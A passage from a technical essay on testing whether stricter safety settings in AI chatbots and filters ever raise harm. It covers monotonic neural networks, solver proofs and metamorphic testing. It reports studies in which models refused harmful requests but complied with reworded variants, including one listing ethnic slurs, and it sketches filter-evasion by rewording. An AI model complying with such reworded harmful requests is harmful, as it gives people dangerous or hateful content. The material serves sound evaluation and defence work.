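| The same, with each loss forced to be monotonic | A safe strictest setting | Expected harm rate of at most 5% | 49, counting each case at its worst |
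| Learn then Test | Independent cases | 90% confidence that the deployed setting is at or below 5% | 36 |
| Stability | A reliable value of *β* | Expected harm rate of at most 5% | 43, if *β* were 0.006 |
| Correction by *D* | Independent cases and a safe strictest setting | Expected harm rate of at most 5% | 8 |

The last figure is so low because *D* depends on the range of the loss and not on how much it varies, which makes the correction larger than necessary when harm is rare. Aldirawi and colleagues also develop versions that use the variance and give smaller corrections. The method does better with more data. In an object-detection test with 2,500 calibration images and 200 settings, correcting by *D* exceeded the target loss in about 1% of random splits and needed an average of 8.7 detections per image. Forcing each loss to be monotonic exceeded the target in about 2% of splits and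 needed an average of 12.6 detections.

Learn then Test looks the most practical of these for a vendor's filter with four settings. It needs no estimate of stability, it permits a usable number of failures, and its guarantee applies to the setting in use.

All of these guarantees assume that future cases resemble the calibration cases, or that the operator knows how they differ and can reweight the data. In Mahato's study, one combination of Claude Opus 4.5 and a Gemini moderator had an upper limit of 14.3% on its intervention rate for ordinary laboratory questions, and it intervened on 3.7% of fresh questions of the same kind. At the same setting, it intervened on 42 of 104 harmless questions (40%), each written as the counterpart of a dangerous one. The model's provider had refused 31 of those 42 before the gate ran, so no threshold could have brought the rate below about 30%.

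## Building and proving monotonic models

The proof for a plain threshold filter requires risk scores to stay fixed when the setting changes, so it fails when the setting is an input to a neural network. For example, a risk model might take the strictness setting and a message's features as inputs and return a single harm score. Ordinary training does not prevent that score from rising at a stricter setting for some messages.

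Engineers can prevent this by restricting the network's structure so that it cannot represent a reversal, or by training it freely and then using a solver to prove that it contains none. Most of the research comes from fields such as lending and medicine. A lending model, for example, should not offer an applicant a smaller loan because her salary is higher. The mathematics is the same when the input is a safety setting. Researchers usually want an output that never falls as an input rises. A harm score must never rise as the setting gets stricter, so the engineer reverses the sign of the setting and applies the same methods.

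### Non-negative weights

A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and applies an activation function to the total. The most common activation, ReLU, turns negative totals into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged.

To make a network monotonic in one input, an engineer can require that the first-layer weights on that input and all weights in later layers are non-negative, and that the activation function never decreases. Raising the input then can't lower the output of any first-layer neuron. The second layer adds up those outputs with non-negative weights, so its outputs can't fall either, and the same is true of each later layer through to the final output. First-layer weights on the other inputs can have any sign, so the network can respond to those inputs in either direction.

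This proves the property for every possible input without testing, but it restricts a ReLU network to convex functions, whose slope never decreases. Each ReLU is convex, and combining ReLUs with non-negative weights keeps the result convex. For a harm score, this means each equal step towards strictness must reduce harm by no more than the step before. No such network can fit harm rates of 10%, 9% and 3% at three evenly spaced settings, even though the rates are monotonic.

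*Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks* (Runje and Shankaranarayana, 2022) demonstrates the problem using the curve *x*³ between −1 and 1. The curve bends downwards on its left half, and going from 2 neurons to 32 barely improved the fit there. If the activations are instead bounded, like the S-shaped sigmoid, a non-negative network can approximate any continuous monotonic function, using at most as many hidden layers as there are inputs. But such networks are hard to train. According to *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks* (2025), poor starting weights can make the gradients that drive learning vanish.

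### Min-max networks

In 1997 Sill, in *Monotonic Networks*, proposed a design that can bend both ways. The network computes many linear functions of the input, sorts them into groups, takes the largest value in each group and outputs the smallest of those:

*y* = minₖ maxⱼ (*w*ₖⱼ · *x* − *t*ₖⱼ).

Here *k* indexes the groups and *j* indexes the linear functions within a group. If no weight is negative, each linear function is non-decreasing, and taking a maximum or a minimum preserves that. The maximum produces the upward bends, and the minimum produces the downward ones. Sill writes each weight as *e* raised to a free parameter, so the weights stay positive under any training algorithm.

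Sill proves that these networks can approximate any continuous monotonic function with bounded slopes as closely as required. The proof places a grid over the input space and gives each grid point its own group, which requires many groups. For three inputs between 0 and 1, slopes of at most 1 and an error of at most 0.1, the construction needs about 30,000.

Real problems can need far fewer groups. Sill predicted the credit ratings of 196 corporate bonds from ten financial ratios and averaged the results over 200 random splits of the data. Monotonic networks with two to five groups had test errors between 3.43 and 3.71. A linear model had an error of 4.09, and ordinary networks had errors between 3.77 and 3.86 when Sill stopped their training early to limit overfitting. Without early stopping, ordinary networks did worse than the linear model. Monotonicity improved accuracy because it ruled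 out some of the patterns that an ordinary network learns from noise.

In a min-max network, a single linear function determines the output for any one example, and the others receive no gradient. *Smooth Min-Max Monotonic Networks* (2024) reports that training often gets stuck for this reason, and replaces the maximum and minimum with smooth, strictly increasing versions.

### Deep lattice networks

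A lattice is a look-up table that stores an output value at each point of a regular grid and interpolates between those values. *Monotonic Calibrated Interpolated Look-Up Tables* (2015) shows that a lattice is monotonic in one input exactly when the stored values are in order along that direction, which makes monotonicity easy to check.

Suppose a lattice stores harm scores for a setting *s* and a message feature *x*, each with grid points at 0 and 1.

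| | *s* = 0 | *s* = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| *x* = 0 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| *x* = 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

The score falls from left to right in both rows. At *x* = 0.5, the interpolated score falls from 0.7 to 0.5. The fall at any other value of *x* is also a weighted average of the falls in the two rows, so comparing the scores within each row proves the property for infinitely many inputs.

The number of comparisons grows quickly with the number of inputs. A lattice with two grid points per input that must be monotonic in all *D* inputs needs *D* × 2^(*D*−1) comparisons, which is 12 for three inputs, 5,120 for ten and over 10 million for twenty. *Deep Lattice Networks and Partial Monotonic Functions* (You, Ding and colleagues, 2017) avoids a single huge table by stacking layers of smaller ones. The network alternates ensembles of lattices with linear layers and calibrators (adjustable piecewise linear curves).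 Because each layer preserves the order, the whole network does too.

*Regularization Strategies for Quantile Regression* (2021) explains that lattices with enough grid points can approximate any continuous relationship on a bounded range. The constraint on one input doesn't restrict the others. However, lattices can get large. Runje and Shankaranarayana call deep lattice networks the most widely used monotonic method in practice, but say they are rigid and need many parameters. Researchers still use them, for instance in *Multi-Horizon Time Series Forecasting of non-parametric CDFs with Deep Lattice Networks* (2025).

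### Three activations in one layer

Runje and Shankaranarayana returned to non-negative weights and changed the activations. In each layer, some neurons use the ordinary ReLU, which bends upwards. Others use its mirror image, min(0, *x*), which bends downwards. The rest use a bounded version, which for ReLU clips the total to between −1 and 1. All three are non-decreasing, so the argument for non-negative weights still applies.

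The resulting network can approximate any continuous monotonic function. The proof requires the bounded neurons, but in the experiments, networks made mostly of the two unbounded kinds were easier to train and more accurate. The engineer marks each input as increasing, decreasing or free, and training then needs no extra steps.

These networks were also small. One test dataset, COMPAS, contains the criminal records of 6,172 people arrested in Florida. Models use it to predict the risk of reoffending, which should not fall as the number of past convictions rises. The new network used 2,317 parameters for this task, compared with 31,403 for a deep lattice network, and was slightly more accurate.

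### Proving monotonicity after training

An engineer who doesn't want to restrict the weights can add a penalty to the training loss whenever the output slopes the wrong way at a sampled point. This encourages monotonicity but doesn't guarantee it, and plots can miss the failures. In *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks*, Liu, Han and colleagues (2020) trained a network on COMPAS with such a penalty and examined one person's record. When they varied each conviction count separately, the predicted risk never fell as the count rose. But they found a second record that had a higher predicted risk than the first, even though none of its counts was higher and everything else was the same.

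Their proof method relies on the fact that a ReLU network consists of linear pieces. In a network with one hidden layer, neuron *i* is either on or off for a given input. If *wᵢ* is its weight on the chosen input and *aᵢ* its weight in the output, the slope of the output is

slope = the sum of *aᵢwᵢzᵢ*, where *zᵢ* is 1 if neuron *i* is on and 0 if it is off.

The slope depends only on which neurons are on. Liu and colleagues use a solver to find the lowest slope that any permitted input can produce. If that slope is zero or more, the network is monotonic everywhere. The problem is a mixed-integer linear program, which combines whole-number variables (the switches *zᵢ*) with linear constraints that tie each switch to the input.

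When the check fails, Liu and colleagues increase the penalty tenfold, retrain and check again. The solver doesn't have to find the exact minimum, because any lower bound that reaches zero is also a proof.

Network size is the main limitation. Checking a network with 100 hidden neurons took under four seconds on a 48-core computer, but Liu and colleagues consider exact solutions impractical at around 1,000 switches. They split deeper networks into pairs of layers and verify each pair separately. If every pair passes, the whole network is monotonic, but a monotonic network can contain a pair that isn't. They therefore apply the penalty to each pair during training.

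### A reversal worked by hand

Suppose a small network gives a message the harm score

*f*(*s*, *x*) = 1 − 0.6 × max(0, *s* − *x*) + 0.8 × max(0, *s* + *x* − 1).

Here *s* is the strictness setting and *x* is a feature of the message, both between 0 and 1. The score is a raw number rather than a probability, so it can exceed 1. A tester takes a message with *x* = 0.2 and tries the loosest, middle and strictest settings.

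| Setting *s* | 0 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm score at *x* = 0.2 | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Did the tester try it? | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

The tester sees the score fall from 1.00 to 0.82 to 0.68 and passes the model. But the score drops to 0.64 at *s* = 0.8 and then rises.

Bounding the slope reveals this without test points. When *s* is greater than *x*, the first hidden neuron is on and contributes −0.6 to the slope in *s*. When *s* + *x* is greater than 1, the second is on and contributes +0.8. Two neurons have only four on-off combinations to check.

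| First neuron | Second neuron | Slope in *s* | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | 0 | *s* = 0.1, *x* = 0.2 |
| On | Off | −0.6 | *s* = 0.5, *x* = 0.2 |
| On | On | +0.2 | *s* = 0.9, *x* = 0.2 |
| Off | On | +0.8 | *s* = 0.5, *x* = 0.9 |

For a harm score never to rise with strictness, its slope must be zero or less everywhere, but two of the combinations have positive slopes. At *x* = 0.2, both neurons are on from *s* = 0.8 to *s* = 1, so the score rises by 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, which is the missed rise from 0.64 to 0.68.

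For a larger network, nobody could list the combinations, so the solver searches them. In this example it would maximise −0.6*z*₁ + 0.8*z*₂, with each *z* equal to 0 or 1, subject to

*z*₁ − 1 ≤ *s* − *x* ≤ *z*₁ and *z*₂ − 1 ≤ *s* + *x* − 1 ≤ *z*₂.

If *s* − *x* is positive, the first constraint forces *z*₁ to be 1, and if it is negative, it forces *z*₁ to be 0. The second constraint does the same for *z*₂. The maximum is 0.8, and the solver returns an input where it occurs, such as *s* = 0.5 and *x* = 0.9. The reversal for a message with *x* = 0.9 is far worse than the one at *x* = 0.2, with the score climbing from 1.00 at the loosest setting to 1.66 at the strictest. The tester would have noticed it by trying the same three settings on this message instead. Testing can find a reversal, but ruling out all reversals requires a bound like this one.

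A small change to the example shows why the solver is useful. If we replace 0.8 with 0.5 and allow only messages with *x* up to 0.4, the second neuron is on only when *s* is at least 0.6. The first neuron is then on too, so the slope is −0.1. The model is monotonic, but a check of the weights' signs would reject it because the second neuron pushes the score up. Such networks are common. In one that Liu and colleagues certified, 42,972 of the 100,000 paths from input to output had the wrong sign.

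A crude bound can fail on this version too. If the solver saves time by letting each *z* take any value between 0 and 1, with the constraints adjusted to the smaller range of *x*, it reports a possible slope of +0.4. This bound is too loose to show whether there is a reversal, so the solver has to restrict each *z* to whole numbers again.

### Retraining on counterexamples

*Counterexample-Guided Learning of Monotonic Neural Networks* (Sivaraman, Millstein and colleagues, 2020) uses a different kind of solver, which looks for pairs of inputs that violate monotonicity. With ordinary networks, up to half of the data points in a dataset on cars' fuel economy had such a counterexample, as did up to 98% in another dataset.

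Their tool, COMET, uses these counterexamples twice. During training, it adds the worst violation for each training point to the data, with a label chosen to correct the order of the outputs. This removed an average of 62% of the counterexamples in the test data, so it does not guarantee monotonicity. At prediction time, the solver searches for the worst violation involving the current input, and COMET replaces the network's output with the output at that point. The corrected function, which Sivaraman and colleagues call an envelope, is monotonic for any network.

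In the worked example at *x* = 0.2, the upper envelope would raise the score to 0.68 for every setting from about 0.73 upwards, and the lower envelope would hold it at 0.64 from 0.8 upwards. If the system uses the score to decide which messages to block, either envelope makes those decisions consistent. But if the score is a forecast of harm and the reversal is real, the lower envelope hides the reversal.

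The guarantee requires a solver run for each prediction. This added a few seconds on the fuel-economy data, and took longer for larger networks. Finding the worst violation for a single feature anywhere in the input space took 48 minutes. A few seconds may be acceptable for a loan decision, but would be awkward for a filter that checks every chat message.

### What the guarantee costs in accuracy

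The next table compares the methods on four datasets. Blog Feedback is about how many comments a blog post will receive, Auto MPG is about fuel economy, and Heart Disease is about a diagnosis. A dash means neither source gives a figure.

| Method | COMPAS accuracy | Blog Feedback error | Auto MPG error | Heart Disease accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, not monotonic | – | – | 9.33 | 85% |
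| Non-negative weights | 67.3% | 0.168 | – | – |
| Min-max network | 67.8% | 0.163 | 10.14 | 75% |
| Deep lattice network | 67.9% | 0.161 | 13.34 | 86% |
| Three activations | 69.2% | 0.154 | 8.37 | 89% |
| Penalty, then proof | 68.8% | 0.158 | – | – |
| COMET | – | – | 8.81 | 86% |

The min-max and lattice networks lost accuracy on some datasets, but the newer methods matched or beat the ordinary network wherever the two were compared. Runje and Shankaranarayana averaged the best five of ten runs, which slightly inflates the results for three activations, while Liu and colleagues averaged all three of their runs. Even so, a monotonic network can be at least as accurate as an ordinary one when the true relationship is monotonic.

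Researchers chose these datasets because they expected the relationships in them to be monotonic. But a safety control may really have a reversal, and a monotonic model of its harm would be wrong there, where accuracy matters. In the previous section, the shop with a fallback model had 34, 29 and then 53 harmful answers as its filter got stricter. If an analyst uses least squares to fit those numbers with a curve that can never rise, the best fit is 38.7 at every setting, and the reversal disappears. Operators should build monotonicity into the models that make decisions, but not into those that measure harm.

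### How hard the check is

*Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, September 2026) classifies the difficulty of several checks that certifiers might want to run on a network. For ReLU networks, checking monotonicity is co-NP-complete. Two inputs whose outputs are in the wrong order are enough to prove that a network is not monotonic, but proving that it is monotonic is, in the worst case, as hard as proving that a logical formula can never be true. Earlier work on extracting rules from networks had already shown that the check is co-NP-complete, and Wurm gives an explicit construction.

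Wurm starts from a formula made of clauses such as "A or B or not C" and builds a ReLU network *g* whose inputs stand for the formula's variables. The output of *g* lies between 0 and 1. It reaches 1 if some assignment satisfies every clause, and it is 0 everywhere if none does. One more neuron takes a new input *t*, also between 0 and 1, and computes max(0, *g* − *t*).

If no assignment satisfies the formula, this output is always 0, so the network is monotonic in *t*. If some assignment satisfies it, the output at that assignment falls from 1 to 0 as *t* rises, so the network isn't monotonic. A checker that was fast on every network could therefore quickly decide whether any such formula can be satisfied, which would prove that P = NP. The network for a formula with 100 variables and 400 clauses needs only about 1,200 neurons.

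The result concerns the worst case, and doesn't establish how much faster than polynomial the running time must grow. Trained networks can be much easier to check than networks built to encode a logic puzzle, as the four-second checks by Liu and colleagues show. Wurm also points out that monotonicity is exactly as hard to check as robustness to small input changes, so existing robustness verifiers can check monotonicity too.

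For networks with sigmoid activations, the check is at least as hard as showing that a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has no real solution. This explains why exact checkers are mostly limited to piecewise linear networks. Wurm considers monotonic architectures a reasonable response to this difficulty, because they replace a hard search with a rule that anyone can verify by reading the weights. The rule also still holds after retraining, whereas a solver's proof applies only to the weights that were checked.

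### Where monotonicity is the safety property

An attacker can't easily remove the harmful parts of a malicious program, but can pad the file with harmless content until a classifier labels it safe. *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification* (Incer et al., 2018) describes a classifier trained so that its maliciousness score never falls when a feature increases. If the features count only things that an attacker can add, no padding can lower the score. An attacker who rewrites the program so that a feature decreases can still evade detection, so the protection depends on choosing features that are hard to reduce. The constraint also lowers the detection rate somewhat, because the classifier can no longer use signs of legitimate software as evidence that a file is safe.

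Pilots may rely on a model's estimate of braking distance, so a network that predicts a shorter stopping distance when the brakes are in worse condition could lead a crew to land on a runway that is too short. *Formal Monotony Analysis of Neural Networks with Mixed Inputs* (Vidot et al., 2022) uses a mixed-integer solver to examine a braking-distance network. The method gives lower and upper bounds on the share of the input space where monotonicity fails, and it can refine them by dividing the space further. This is more useful to a certifier than a yes-or-no answer because it shows how large the problem is and where it occurs.

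In late 2026, researchers used monotonicity to prove that physical systems stay safe. A barrier certificate is a function of a system's state that is low wherever the system can start and high wherever it is unsafe. If the function can never rise above a fixed level between those low and high values, the system never becomes unsafe. Finding such a function usually requires dense sampling of the possible states, which is infeasible when the system has many variables.

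*Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour, 2026) considers systems, such as many traffic networks, in which a larger state now never leads to a smaller state later. It also assumes that if a state is unsafe, every larger state is too. It proves that such a system is safe if and only if it has a monotonic certificate, which a monotonic neural network can learn.

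In a monotonic model, one check can cover a whole range of states. Suppose a queue keeps 80% of its cars each minute and receives up to 10 new ones. If it has 50 cars, it will have at most 0.8 × 50 + 10 = 50 a minute later. A shorter queue or fewer arrivals can't produce a longer queue, so this calculation proves that a queue that starts with 50 or fewer cars will never exceed 50. Alavi and colleagues apply the same idea to unknown systems by querying a simulator at the corners of a finite number of cells. They certified a traffic network with 1,000 state variables and an oscillator network with 13,659, while competing methods failed to converge or ran out of memory. Their guarantee assumes that the system is monotonic and the simulator is accurate.

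An extension, *Data-Driven Compositional Safety Verification of Interconnected Monotone Systems*, covers systems whose parts are monotonic even though the whole is not. Its method learns a certificate for each part and adds a condition on how the parts connect.

Monotonicity can also help verify networks that are not monotonic themselves. Fingerhut, Koller and Althoff (2026), in *Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification Without Set Propagation*, build a network as one monotonic subnetwork minus another. A monotonic function takes its lowest and highest values at opposite corners of a range of inputs, so running both subnetworks at those two corners gives guaranteed limits on the output. These limits can be loose. For a function whose true range is 0 to 1, one way of splitting it gives limits of −2 and 2, and a better way gives −1 and 1. Fingerhut and colleagues therefore train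 the network to keep the limits tight. On a pendulum benchmark with a three-layer network, this reduced accuracy slightly, from 99.4% to 98.8% of variation explained.

### What a proof covers

These proofs are all about a number that a network computes. A proof that the harm score never rises with strictness applies to harm in the world only if the score tracks that harm. It also doesn't cover the rest of the system, such as the shop's fallback model.

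An operator could put a language model inside a provably monotonic filter. The language model would turn each message into a list of numbers, and a small constrained network would combine them with the setting. As long as the numbers describing the message don't depend on the setting, changing the setting can't move the filter's score the wrong way for any message. Liu and colleagues did something similar with chest X-rays. A large image network processed each X-ray, and the predicted risk of disease was provably monotonic in the patient's age and number of follow-up examinations.

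No such proof covers the text a large language model writes. There is no agreed function that converts that text into an amount of harm. The models are also far too large for current solvers, and their internal operations are not piecewise linear.

Formal work on language models remains at a much smaller scale. *BernBRS* (Albool and Shoukry, 2026) computes guaranteed bounds for a network trained to imitate part of TinyBERT, a small language model used as a text classifier. The imitation has more convenient mathematics, but Albool and Shoukry could only test by experiment how well its bounds carry over to TinyBERT itself. An operator who wants to know whether a firmer safety prompt ever makes a chatbot less safe has to test the chatbot.

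## Metamorphic testing of safety settings

Chatbots are hard to test partly because testers often can't say what the right output is. If a customer asks whether she can take two medicines together, many answers would be acceptable, and someone with medical training would have to check each one. Software engineers call this the oracle problem, where an oracle is any means of determining which outputs are correct.

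Metamorphic testing avoids the problem by comparing outputs with each other. A tester may not know the square of 1,234.5, but she knows that a squaring program should give the same result for −1,234.5. If the two results differ, the program has a fault.

The computer scientist T. Y. Chen introduced metamorphic testing in 1998, originally to generate further test cases from existing ones. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, found no studies applying it to language software before 2018, but research has grown quickly since. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a survey Chen co-wrote, covers 93 studies.

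A metamorphic test begins with a source case, which is an ordinary input. The tester changes it in a known way to produce a follow-up case. A metamorphic relation is a rule about how the two outputs must compare. It has the form

*R*ᵢ(*x*₁, *x*₂) ⇒ *R*ₒ(*f*(*x*₁), *f*(*x*₂)),

where *f* is the program, *R*ᵢ is the relation between the inputs and *R*ₒ is the relation that the outputs must then have. In the squaring example, *R*ᵢ is *x*₂ = −*x*₁ and *R*ₒ is *f*(*x*₂) = *f*(*x*₁). A pair of cases that satisfies *R*ᵢ but not *R*ₒ is a violation.

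To test a safety control this way, the tester treats the setting as part of the input. Each case is then a prompt and a setting, and case-by-case monotonicity becomes a metamorphic relation.

### Four relations for a safety control

Let *h*(*x*, *s*) be the harm from the system's response to prompt *x* at setting *s*, and let *t* be a stricter setting than *s*.

| Relation | Source case | Follow-up case | What must hold | What a violation reveals |
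|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter setting | *x* at *s* | *x* at *t* | *h*(*x*, *t*) ≤ *h*(*x*, *s*) | A reversal on this prompt |
| More dangerous prompt | *x* at *s* | A more dangerous version of *x* at *s* | If the system refuses *x*, it also refuses the more dangerous version | A control that misjudges which prompts are riskier |
| Added safeguard | *x* with some safeguards on | *x* with the same safeguards and one more | Harm is no higher | Safeguards that interfere with each other |
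| Stricter setting, reworded prompt | *x* at *s* | A paraphrase *x*′ at *t* | *h*(*x*′, *t*) ≤ *h*(*x*, *s*) | Protection that depends on wording |

The stricter-setting relation is the most direct test of monotonicity. Testers should apply it to every neighbouring pair of settings, because testing only widely spaced settings can miss a reversal, as happened with the harm score in the previous section.

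The relation for more dangerous prompts compares refusals instead of harm. A comparison of harm would fail even if the control treated both requests alike, because answering the more dangerous one does more harm. A filter violates the relation if it blocks "How do I pick a lock?" but allows "How do I pick my neighbour's lock while she's asleep?" The filter's risk scores are then in the wrong order, so an operator who tightens the threshold will block some mild requests before worse ones. This violation isn't a reversal, because the setting never changed.

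The added-safeguard relation is useful when a system combines several controls. Many combinations can't be ranked by strictness, but turning on one more safeguard and leaving the rest unchanged clearly makes the configuration stricter. The relation can still fail, as it might with Azure's agent guardrails, which replace the model's guardrail instead of adding to it.

Rewording the prompt tests whether a fix works beyond the case that led to it. An operator who tightens a filter after a complaint will probably retry the offending prompt and see that the filter now blocks it. But a customer who phrases the same request differently may still get the harmful answer.

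A violation of this relation doesn't prove a reversal, because the tester has changed both the wording and the setting. If *h*(*x*′, *t*) is greater than *h*(*x*, *s*), then the paraphrase is more harmful than the original at the looser setting, or the stricter setting is more harmful than the looser one for the paraphrase, or both. Running the paraphrase at the looser setting distinguishes these cases.

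### One test from prompt to verdict

Suppose the shop from earlier sections sells cleaning products, and its firm safety prompt includes an instruction not to discuss poisons. A tester wants to know whether the firm prompt is ever less safe than the mild one. Zheng and colleagues divide a metamorphic test into four phases, which here would go as follows:

1. **Choose a source case.** The tester takes a question from a customer who has poured bleach into a blocked drain and wants to know how to use the shop's acidic drain cleaner next. She pairs it with the mild prompt.
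2. **Create the follow-up case.** She keeps the question word for word and replaces the mild prompt with the firm one.
3. **Run both cases.** Under the mild prompt, the chatbot warns the customer that mixing the two products would release toxic gas. Under the firm prompt, it omits the warning and explains how much drain cleaner to pour.
4. **Check the relation.** The tester gives the answer a harm score of 0 under the mild prompt and 1 under the firm prompt. The score should not have risen, so the verdict is a violation.

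The tester didn't need to write an ideal answer, but she had to decide which answer was more harmful. This is easy here but can be hard in other cases, as it was for the automated judges in Mahato's biology study. A person should therefore read both answers before the tester reports a reversal. The tester should also repeat both runs, in case the difference came from the model's random choice of words.

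### What tests of language models have found

Cho and colleagues reviewed 1,024 papers and found 44 that stated explicit metamorphic relations for language tasks. They catalogued 191 relations and implemented 36 of them to test GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B and Hermes 2. The models had to answer questions about a passage, judge whether one sentence follows from another, rate the sentiment of a text, and identify how two things in a text are related. They ran 561,267 test groups, each made up of a source case and its follow-ups.

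On average, 18% of the groups violated their relation. GPT-4 had the lowest rate, 14%, and Hermes 2 the highest, 21%. Rates varied much more between relations, from 0% to 80%. *LLMORPH* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2026), a paper about the software that ran these tests, describes one fault in detail. GPT-4o read a passage saying that glaciers form in a cirque and had to say which features glaciers themselves form. It correctly answered "unknown", but answered "cirque" after the software added random spaces to the text.

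Many violations were false positives. The researchers read 967 violations and judged only 62% to be real faults. The share of false positives ranged from 0% to 70%, depending on the relation and the task. The most common cause was a transformation that changed the prompt too much or too little. For instance, a relation that adds misspellings turned "capital" into "apitpul" in a question about Chile, which made the question hard for anyone to understand. In other cases the software compared the outputs badly, for example by failing to recognise that "unknown" and a longer answer meant the same thing.

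Tests that switch to a stricter setting or add a safeguard should avoid errors from transforming the user's prompt, because they leave it unchanged. A judge can still misread the outputs. Tests that reword the prompt or make it more dangerous are open to both kinds of error.

Metamorphic tests also miss faults that affect both outputs in the same way. Cho and colleagues could measure this because the datasets came with correct answers. The models answered about 37% of the source cases incorrectly, and nearly three quarters of those wrong answers still satisfied the relation. A safety control that does equal harm at both settings will likewise pass every test of the stricter-setting relation, so an operator also needs to measure the harm rate at each setting.

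Most relations in the catalogue require the output to stay the same or to change in some unspecified way. Only a few specify the direction of change, which a test of monotonicity needs. One of these is that adding an emphasising adverb to a text should make its sentiment stronger, and the models violated it in 14% of tests. The catalogue also has 11 relations for content moderation, which require the moderation verdict to stay the same when a message is disguised, for example by splitting words or substituting lookalike characters. The experiment did not include a moderation task.

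### Tests aimed at safety

In *Safety Evaluation for Large Language Models with Metamorphic Testing*, Xing, Huang and Zhao (2026) apply the method to safety. Their benchmark, LLMSafetyChoice, contains 11,911 multiple-choice questions in Chinese and English. They tested 11 models on the original questions and on seven transformed versions, one for each metamorphic relation. With eight categories of harm in each language, this produced 11 × 16 × 8 = 1,408 evaluation scenarios. The transformed versions revealed safety weaknesses that the original questions had not.

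Multiple-choice answers are easy to compare exactly, which removes one source of false positives. In the experiment by Cho and colleagues, the task with three possible answers had no such false positives. However, a model that picks the safe option from a list may still write something unsafe when a user asks an open question.

In *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models*, Moshood, Bolante and colleagues (2026) derive tests from developers' own safety claims. They identified 56 claims in the system cards where Anthropic and OpenAI describe how Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 behave, and judged that 29 could be tested by prompting the model. For 11 of these, a model would contradict the claim by refusing a harmful request and then complying with a variant of it. An existing benchmark had suitable prompts for nine of the 11.

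Both models refused more than 95% of the 97 original prompts. The researchers then created 1,836 variants by paraphrasing, replacing or deleting words, switching between first and third person, and changing which social group a request mentioned. Automated judges flagged 312 cases in which a model refused the original but complied with a variant. Human reviewers confirmed only 19 of them, but these contradicted six of the nine claims. In one case, Claude Opus 4.8 refused to list slurs against one ethnic group but listed slurs against another when given a reworded request. It did so again in all four repeat runs.

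The drop from 312 to 19 shows why testers should check the apparent failures as well as a random sample of test prompts. In a sample of 150 variants, 89% kept the harmful intent of the original, compared with only 28% of the 312 apparent failures. A change that accidentally makes a request innocent also makes the model more likely to answer it, so faulty variants are more common among the apparent failures. The reviewers' agreement on these cases was moderate (κ = 0.56), so the count of 19 is somewhat uncertain.

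Moshood and colleagues report "no counterexample observed" for the other three claims and do not treat them as verified. Anyone reporting a test of monotonicity should be equally careful.

None of these three projects tested a change of safety setting. Cho and colleagues kept the task instructions fixed and changed only the text that the model had to process. Xing and colleagues transformed the questions. Moshood and colleagues ran both models at their default settings without a system prompt. The closest of the 191 catalogued relations is that adding a security instruction to a question should not change the answer, but Cho and colleagues did not implement it. This evidence is about how wording affects a model's behaviour, so an operator can't use it to estimate how often a stricter setting makes responses less safe. Running each test prompt at two or more settings could help answer that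 question.

### Searching for reversals

If reversals are rare, a tester who picks prompts at random may never find one. Sharma and Wehrheim (2020), in *Testing Monotonicity of Machine Learning Models*, developed a guided search that works on any classifier that the tester can query. It has four steps:

1. Collect the classifier's answers to many inputs, mostly random ones.
2. Train a decision tree, a simple chain of if-then rules, to imitate those answers.
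3. Ask a logic solver for two inputs on which the tree violates monotonicity.
4. Try both inputs on the real classifier. If they violate monotonicity there too, the search has succeeded. Otherwise, vary the pair to get further candidates, and if those also fail, add the classifier's answers to the data and retrain the tree.

One example is a lending model that should never offer a smaller loan to someone with a longer employment contract. The solver finds two applicants with the same income and contract lengths of 9 and 10. The tree offers the first applicant a high loan and the second a medium one.

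Sharma and Wehrheim trained 90 classifiers, using nine algorithms on ten datasets, and compared their search with two random methods. One generated random pairs of inputs, and the other chose each new pair to be as different as possible from the earlier ones. Each method could try about 1,000 pairs per classifier.

| Search method | Classifiers with a reversal found, out of 90 | Reversals found in classifiers built to be monotonic, out of 10 |
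|---|---|---|
| Guided search | 68 | 2 |
| Random pairs, spread out | 58 | 0 |
| Random pairs | 42 | 0 |

The last column covers LightGBM, a program that lets engineers require monotonicity during training. Two of its ten classifiers still had reversals, which both random methods missed. An architecture that guarantees monotonicity in theory is still worth testing, because the software may not fully enforce the guarantee.

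The guided search also missed reversals in nine classifiers where a random method found them. Those classifiers came from two datasets that were hard to learn, and the decision trees imitated them poorly. Together the three methods found reversals in 77 of the 90 classifiers, so it makes sense to use more than one.

These tests changed only the inputs that were supposed to have a monotonic effect and kept everything else about the applicant the same. Sharma and Wehrheim also define a stronger property, which must hold even when everything else changes. Hardly any useful safety control would satisfy it, because the most dangerous prompt at the strict setting would have to cause no more harm than the most innocent prompt at the loose setting.

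The experiments used tables of data with 4 to 24 features each. To apply the search to a chatbot, a tester would have to describe each prompt by a few features, such as its topic, language and length. The tester could then use the decision tree to choose which kinds of prompt to try at both settings.

### How many tests *n* safeguards need

An operator with *n* safeguards, each on or off, has 2ⁿ configurations. With 20 safeguards there are about a million, too many to test individually. Property testing, a branch of theoretical computer science, studies how few configurations a tester needs to check.

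For one test prompt and a system with *n* on/off safeguards, let *f* be 1 for each configuration that handles the prompt safely and 0 for each that doesn't. The function is monotone if switching on safeguards never changes *f* from 1 to 0. It is *ε*-far from monotone if at least a share *ε* of its 2ⁿ values would have to change to make it monotone. *Boolean function monotonicity testing requires (almost) $n^{1/2}$ queries* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) sets out the standard version of the problem, in which a tester must accept every monotone function and reject every *ε*-far function, each with a probability of at least 2/3. The tester may accept or reject functions that are neither monotone nor *ε*-far.

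The simplest method, the edge tester, dates from 1998. It picks a random configuration and a random safeguard, then compares the results with that safeguard on and off. Naik (2026), in *Quantum Copy Complexity of Testing Monotonicity and Other Properties*, uses the known result that if *f* is *ε*-far from monotone, at least a fraction *ε*/*n* of the pairs that differ only in one safeguard are reversals. The chance that *m* random pairs include no reversals is therefore at most (1 − *ε*/*n*)ᵐ. The table shows how many pairs bring this below 5% when *ε* is 0.1.

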